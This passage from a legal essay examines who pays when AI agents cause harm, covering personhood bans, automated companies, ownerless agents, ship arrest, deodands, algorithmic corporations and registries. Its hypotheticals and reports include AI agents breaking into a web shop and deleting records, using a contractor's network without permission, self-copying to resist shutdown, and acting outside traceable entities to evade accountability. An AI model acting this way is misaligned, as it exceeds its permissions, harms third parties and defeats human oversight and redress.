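Several American states have taken the opposite course from Argentina. Idaho declared in 2022 that AI, animals, natural features and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota changed its legal definition of a person in 2023 to exclude AI. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies, including courts, to grant or recognise legal personality for AI. These laws were partly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals, which explains why Utah's law also covers plants, weather and astronomical objects.

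Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025 and still pending, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, or serving as a director, officer or manager of a company. It would make the people and companies behind an AI system responsible for the harm it does. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the legislature's term ends at the end of December. Missouri legislators introduced a similar bill in 2025.

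| Law or bill | Denies AI legal personality | Bars AI from owning property | Bars AI from managing a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho (2022) | Yes | Not expressly | No |
| North Dakota (2023) | Yes | Not expressly | No |
| Utah (2024) | Yes | Not expressly | No |
| Ohio HB 469 (pending) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An AI system without legal personality cannot own anything in its own name, so an express ban on ownership adds little, and the last column matters more. Under Bayern's plan, the legal person is the LLC, which all these states recognise, and the plan does not claim personhood for the program. The laws of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah therefore do not clearly stop it. Ohio's bill might, although Bayern could reply that his program holds no position in the company, since the operating agreement only requires the company to do what the program decides.

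Hoel and Aguirre address this problem more directly in *The Rights Monster* (November 2026), which warns about machine corporations and demands that natural persons control companies. Such a rule would cover Bayern's LLC whatever job title the program had. It would be harder to enforce than a ban on AI directors, because a registry can check whether a company has a human director but not whether that director ever disagrees with the software. Courts have long dealt with directors who lend their names to a company and sign whatever the real owner puts in front of them, and such directors can be liable for failing to do their job. Applying the same liability to human directors who defer to AI would give them a reason to read what they sign.

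### The web shop's claim in Argentina

If the wholesaler in the purchasing case employs people in its daily business, it is not an automated company, and Article 14 would not apply. The web shop would instead rely on Argentina's existing civil code, which imposes strict liability for activities that are dangerous by nature or because of the means used. A court could well decide that letting an AI agent act on its own on other companies' websites is such an activity. The shop could then claim its €300,000 against all the wholesaler's assets.

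The draft would let the wholesaler move its purchasing into a separate automated company. Suppose that company has €40,000 in capital, of which the wholesaler has paid in 25%, the draft's default for cash contributions, and owns nothing else. Under Article 14 the shop might win easily, without having to prove that anyone was careless, and could then collect €10,000. If the company went into liquidation, the liquidator could make the wholesaler pay the other €30,000 it had promised. The shop would still lose €260,000, and more if the supplier also claimed its €60,000 from the company.

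To recover the rest, the shop would have to hold the wholesaler itself liable. Article 3 lets a court disregard a company that someone has used to break the law or frustrate the rights of others, and the shop would not need to prove intent to defraud. But courts must apply the article narrowly, and its listed grounds do not include lack of capital. A wholesaler that set up the company for ordinary business reasons would have a good defence.

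The civil code may offer the shop a better route, because it extends liability for a dangerous activity to anyone who uses it or profits from it, even through someone else. The shop could argue that the wholesaler is liable in its own right, as the business the AI agent was buying for, and not merely as a shareholder. The wholesaler would reply that this defeats the purpose of limited liability, and the draft does not resolve the conflict.

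The shop could also sue a director who had given the AI agent unrestricted internet access, if it can show that he breached his duties. Under the rival bill, it could sue the named human who answers for the system's lawful operation as well, since breaking into a computer system is unlawful. That person is unlikely to have €300,000 either, so the insurance would be worth more to the shop, provided the purchasing company was large or risky enough to need it.

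## What happens when no responsible person can be found?

An AI agent that breaks into the web shop from a rented server may leave only a network address, so the shop may not know whom to sue. With an automated company under the Argentine draft, the shop would know, because even that company would be listed in a public register.

When nobody seems to be behind an AI agent, there are three possible explanations. The deployer may be hiding. Many people and companies may have contributed to the harm, with no way of telling whose contribution caused it. Or the AI agent may be running on its own money, with no owner in any practical sense. Courts already have ways of dealing with hidden deployers and groups of contributors, but very few for an AI agent without an owner.

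### Hidden deployers

Victims of ordinary hackers have the same problem. Since *Norwich Pharmacal v. Customs and Excise* (1973), English courts have been able to order a company that is innocently mixed up in someone else's wrong to reveal who did it. American courts let a claimant sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then demand records that may identify him. The web shop could first seek records from the company that rented out the server, then from whoever processed the rental payments.

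These orders can only produce information that somebody has recorded. Engineers are developing standard ways to log what AI agents do, but Srinivasan (2026) points out that such logs cannot link a harmful act to the responsible developer unless the AI agent has an identity to record. A log might show when an AI agent deleted the shop's records, to the minute, but not whose agent it was.

The Hugging Face break-in was traced to OpenAI, so there was a company to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that future attacks could be harder to trace, for example if a criminal deploys the AI agent and hides his involvement.

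### Many contributors

An AI agent may run on a model that one company trained, a second company altered and a stranger merged with another model. It may also pass parts of its task to other AI agents. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that tort law has long had ways to distribute liability among several parties. Under joint and several liability, for instance, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of the wrongdoers.

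Some courts let a victim recover from several careless people without proving which of them caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the pellet was not his. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken sue several of its manufacturers, each of which would pay in proportion to its market share.

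The EU's Expert Group recommended a similar rule in 2019. If several companies cooperate to supply parts of one system, and the victim can show that one of the parts caused the damage but not which one, each company should be liable for the whole loss. This would help the web shop against companies that have contracts with each other. It would not cover an AI agent that someone assembled from free software whose developers never cooperated, and it would be harsh to make a volunteer pay €300,000 because she once corrected some of the code. All these rules also require the victim to name at least some members of the group.

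### AI agents without an owner

Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, calls an AI agent "untethered" if there is no practical way to trace its actions to a legally accountable person or organisation. The term covers some agents whose deployers are hidden, such as in North Korea, as well as agents whose creators have died and agents that people have deliberately set free. Some platforms already let people create AI agents that have no activity logs or off switch and that duplicate themselves when someone tries to stop them.

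Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, it keeps running, and years later it harms someone.

An AI agent whose owner has died probably still has a legal owner, because a dead person's property passes to the heirs or, if there are none, usually to the state. But an heir who has never heard of the agent cannot have been careless with it, and may be able to refuse the inheritance. In practice, an AI agent that appears to have no owner will usually have a legal owner who does not know about it or cannot control it.

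Deliberate release is easier to deal with. Under Britain's Animals Act 1971, a person who abandons an animal remains its keeper until somebody else takes over. A legislature could copy this rule so that whoever releases an AI agent stays liable for what it does, though the victim would still have to find that person.

### Five doctrines without a defendant

Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, has examined how existing law handles this problem. In her abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she sorts AI agents into those that one firm builds and deploys, those whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. She then applies agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability to each group.

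All five approaches fail when nobody can identify a developer or deployer, because each needs someone to bear the responsibility. Agency law needs a principal, and product liability needs a manufacturer or seller. Enterprise liability, which makes a business pay for the typical risks of its activities, needs a business. A negligence claim needs someone who was careless. Even strict liability, which answered much of Matthias's argument about the responsibility gap, needs a keeper or an operator.

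Rajagopalan does not think that legal personality would solve this. She argues that nonhuman legal persons, from the Roman corporation to the Hindu idol, have always acted through humans whom the law can find, question and replace. Personality alone would give an ownerless AI agent "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". The shop could name the AI agent in its claim, but nobody would answer the claim, there would be nothing to collect, and the AI agent would keep operating.

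Her argument is convincing for AI agents that have no owner. If a deployer exists but is hiding, the five doctrines still apply, and better evidence would help the victim more than a new kind of defendant would.

### Arresting a ship

When a creditor brings a claim against a ship, a court officer arrests it, traditionally by fixing a warrant to it. The ship may not then leave port. The owner can get it released by providing security, usually a guarantee from a bank or insurer, and the claim then continues against the guarantee. If nobody provides security, the court can sell the ship.

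In American law, a ship can be held liable even when its owner did nothing wrong. In *The China* (1868), the ship had taken on a pilot because New York law required it, and the pilot caused a collision. The US Supreme Court held the ship liable, although its owners had not been free to choose the pilot.

None of this makes the ship a person in the ordinary sense. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that a suit against a thing gives the court power over the rights of unknown or absent people. One American case was called *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, but nobody thought the casks had done anything wrong. A legislature could therefore allow suits against AI agents without making them legal persons.

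Leibo and colleagues would grant ownerless AI agents some legal personality, mainly to make them "addressable", meaning that others can identify them, communicate with them and impose consequences on them. Making an agent addressable could involve an entry in a register or a cryptographic identifier that works even when no owner is known.

An ownerless AI agent has nobody to offer security, and seizing one copy of it would achieve little. But a court could usefully seize funds in a bank account, prepaid computing time or cryptocurrency, because copying the agent does not copy these assets.

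Cryptocurrency is the hardest of these to collect. In 2020 the US government brought a forfeiture case against about 69,370 bitcoin that a hacker had stolen from Silk Road, an illegal online market. It could take the bitcoin because the hacker had handed them over. A court can order forfeiture without the secret key to a wallet, but it may be unable to collect anything unless an exchange or the currency's issuer can freeze the funds.

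### The deodand

Until 1846, English law confiscated things that had caused a person's death. A coroner's jury identified the object, such as a cart or a horse, and set its value. The Crown then took the object or, more often, that sum. This forfeiture was called a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God", and it did not depend on anyone being at fault. Alexander and her colleagues mention that people in medieval Europe sometimes thought such objects contained evil spirits.

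Railways made the deodand much more expensive. After a train ran into a landslip near Sonning in 1841, killing several passengers, a jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and trucks. In 1846, Parliament abolished deodands and gave the families of people killed by someone's wrongful act a right to damages.

The deodand would be a poor model for compensation because the money normally went to the Crown, not the victim's family. It also worked best when an owner was willing to pay to keep his cart, and an ownerless AI agent has nobody to pay for it.

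A more useful idea is that the state may act against a dangerous thing before finding a culprit. A court could order hosting companies to shut down every copy of an AI agent they find, even if nobody knows who started it. This might protect the next web shop, but the first would still have lost €300,000.

### Dogs, wolves and digital collars

Seán Boddy and colleagues draw on medieval English law on dogs and wolves to sort AI agents by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to an owner, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). A Pomeranian is fairly safe and has an owner, while a wolf is dangerous and has none. The Charter of the Forest of 1217 and related laws set different rules for different kinds of canine. Dogs in the royal forests, for example, had to have claws cut from their front feet so they could not chase the king's deer.

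Boddy and colleagues propose a "digital collar" for AI agents with an owner. The collar would identify the responsible principal and describe what the agent can do. Agents without a principal would get a legal body through a form of incorporation, and would need assets or insurance before they could use the open network. Boddy and colleagues believe some "wild" agents would incorporate voluntarily to get access.

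The security would be in place before the harm happened, so the court would not need to catch any particular copy, which is a real advantage over arresting an AI agent afterwards. But an AI agent that can get network access some other way has little reason to incorporate, and the most dangerous agents may well be in that position. Asking for money at registration is also difficult, as Pearson and her co-author point out, because an AI agent that can pay must already have earned the money outside the system, unless someone lends it.

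### Thin and thick identity

Before a court can seize anything, it has to know which AI agent did the damage. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a man in 2030 who lets an AI agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent copies itself seventeen times and consults other companies' AI systems. Three months later, the FBI tells him his home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the plan.

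Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might need here. Thin identity links each act to a human principal, much as banking rules link each account to a customer. Thick identity picks out one lasting AI agent, with its own coherent goals, from among many copies and helpers.

The web shop mainly needs thin identity, because it wants to find someone who can pay. Thick identity matters if the law tries to deter AI agents directly, as Salib and Goldstein suggest, because a court must then fine the right agent. But AI agents have no bodies, and the boundaries between them can change within minutes. Copies of one model may pursue different goals, and AI agents from rival companies may work towards the same goal.

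### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal person, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), they compare it to the ordinary corporation, which provided a named defendant when businesses became too large and complicated for the law to identify one. According to Hadfield and colleagues, a proposal introduced in Delaware in July 2026 would create a similar entity, the "Artificial Intelligence Company".

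An A-corp's acts count in law only if they carry its digital certificate. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can grant narrower permissions to other AI agents. This provides thin identity, because the certificate can be traced to the owner. The owner is responsible if he could reasonably have prevented the harm.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. Suppose an AI manager controls an A-corp with €50,000 and uses the money to pursue a goal. If it shares control with an AI agent that has a different goal, that agent may spend the money on something else. The manager therefore has a reason to share control only with AI agents that have the same goal. A-corps whose managers choose badly will tend to run out of money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with stable goals, so a fine would affect the AI agents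 responsible.

This is an ingenious way to avoid counting AI agents, but it works only if they need the A-corp's money. Pearson and her co-author object that an AI agent could act outside its A-corp to keep the law from connecting it with what it was doing. The break-in at the web shop is a good example, because an agent can get round a login page without the certificate that a supplier could insist on seeing before accepting an order.

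An AI agent could also split its activities among many A-corps, which raises the same problem that other thinly funded entities raise. Arbel and colleagues reply that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries, because doing so would make the company hard to run. Pearson and her co-author doubt that an AI agent without a large organisation would find splitting so inconvenient.

The A-corp needs a human owner, so it could prevent some AI agents from becoming untraceable, but it offers no remedy against one that already has no human behind it.

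### Registration and refusal of service

Several proposals would make it harder for AI agents to operate without an accountable person behind them. The most elaborate is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026. It keeps AI agents classed as property. An independent register would list each agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified legal person. Machine-readable legal documents would set out what the agent may do, and software would check its actions against them as it works. The responsible person could withdraw the agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered AI agents.

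Hadfield and colleagues propose a lighter system that would not need new legislation. A registry would link an AI agent to its principal and issue an identifier that works like a number plate. Other parties could see that the AI agent has a registered principal without learning who it is, and the registry could disclose the name through a legal process if something went wrong. Each business would decide how much to check. The system protects privacy better, but optional checks leave more room for unregistered AI agents.

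Rajagopalan's system has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout the AI agent's life, and suspension. She borrows from the law of the sea, which lets a warship board a vessel that has no nationality. Similarly, service providers could refuse any AI agent that cannot show it is registered. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, also proposes a register, and wants money available to resolve disputes when AI agents handle financial transactions or take significant risks.

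Any register has a problem with copying, because a thousand copies of an AI agent could present the same identifier. The IETF draft *Agent Identity Registry* (2026) would tie each identity to a secret key built into a physical device, so anyone creating a thousand false identities would have to buy a thousand devices. This shows which device was used to verify an agent, but somebody could still change the software that uses that device.

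Pearson and her co-author would start with the companies that rent out computing power, since no AI agent can run without it. They accept that some providers will not comply, and that some agents will run on private hardware, use stolen credentials or pay a human to lend them a name. Registration would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. It could still be worthwhile, because every provider that complies makes it more expensive to operate outside the system.

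### The purchasing case with an untraceable deployer

Suppose that the wholesaler gave a false name to everyone it dealt with and paid for its server in cryptocurrency.

The supplier can protect itself fairly easily by asking for payment before it ships €60,000 worth of goods to a stranger. If it has already shipped them on credit, it at least has a delivery address.

The web shop has only the network address. It gets a court order against the hosting company and learns the false name. If it can find out which model the AI agent used, it can try to prove that the developer was careless. That will be very difficult if the model was free to download and several strangers had altered it.

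The shop's customer, who lost €2,000, may do better under the Product Liability Directive. If he cannot identify a manufacturer within the EU, he can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does not answer within a month becomes liable itself. But this only helps if somebody sold the AI agent.

If a court found €20,000 in a wallet and managed to freeze it, the victims could at least share the money in proportion to their losses. The shop would get about €16,600, an unpaid supplier about €3,300 and the customer about €110.

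Compulsory registration would have helped the supplier more than the shop. The supplier could have refused an order from an unregistered AI agent, but the shop never agreed to deal with the agent at all. Registration would have helped the shop only if the hosting company had also required it and the registered name had been real.

A compensation fund like the one Parliament suggested in 2017 could pay victims even when there is no defendant. The Directive lets states set up schemes for victims of defective products who have nobody to claim from, but such a scheme could pay only the customer, not the shop. A wider fund would have to guard against fraud. EU law lets the funds for motor accidents refuse most claims for property damage when nobody has identified the car, since such accidents are easy to invent. The shop might likewise have to prove that an unknown AI agent, not one of its own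 employees, destroyed its records.
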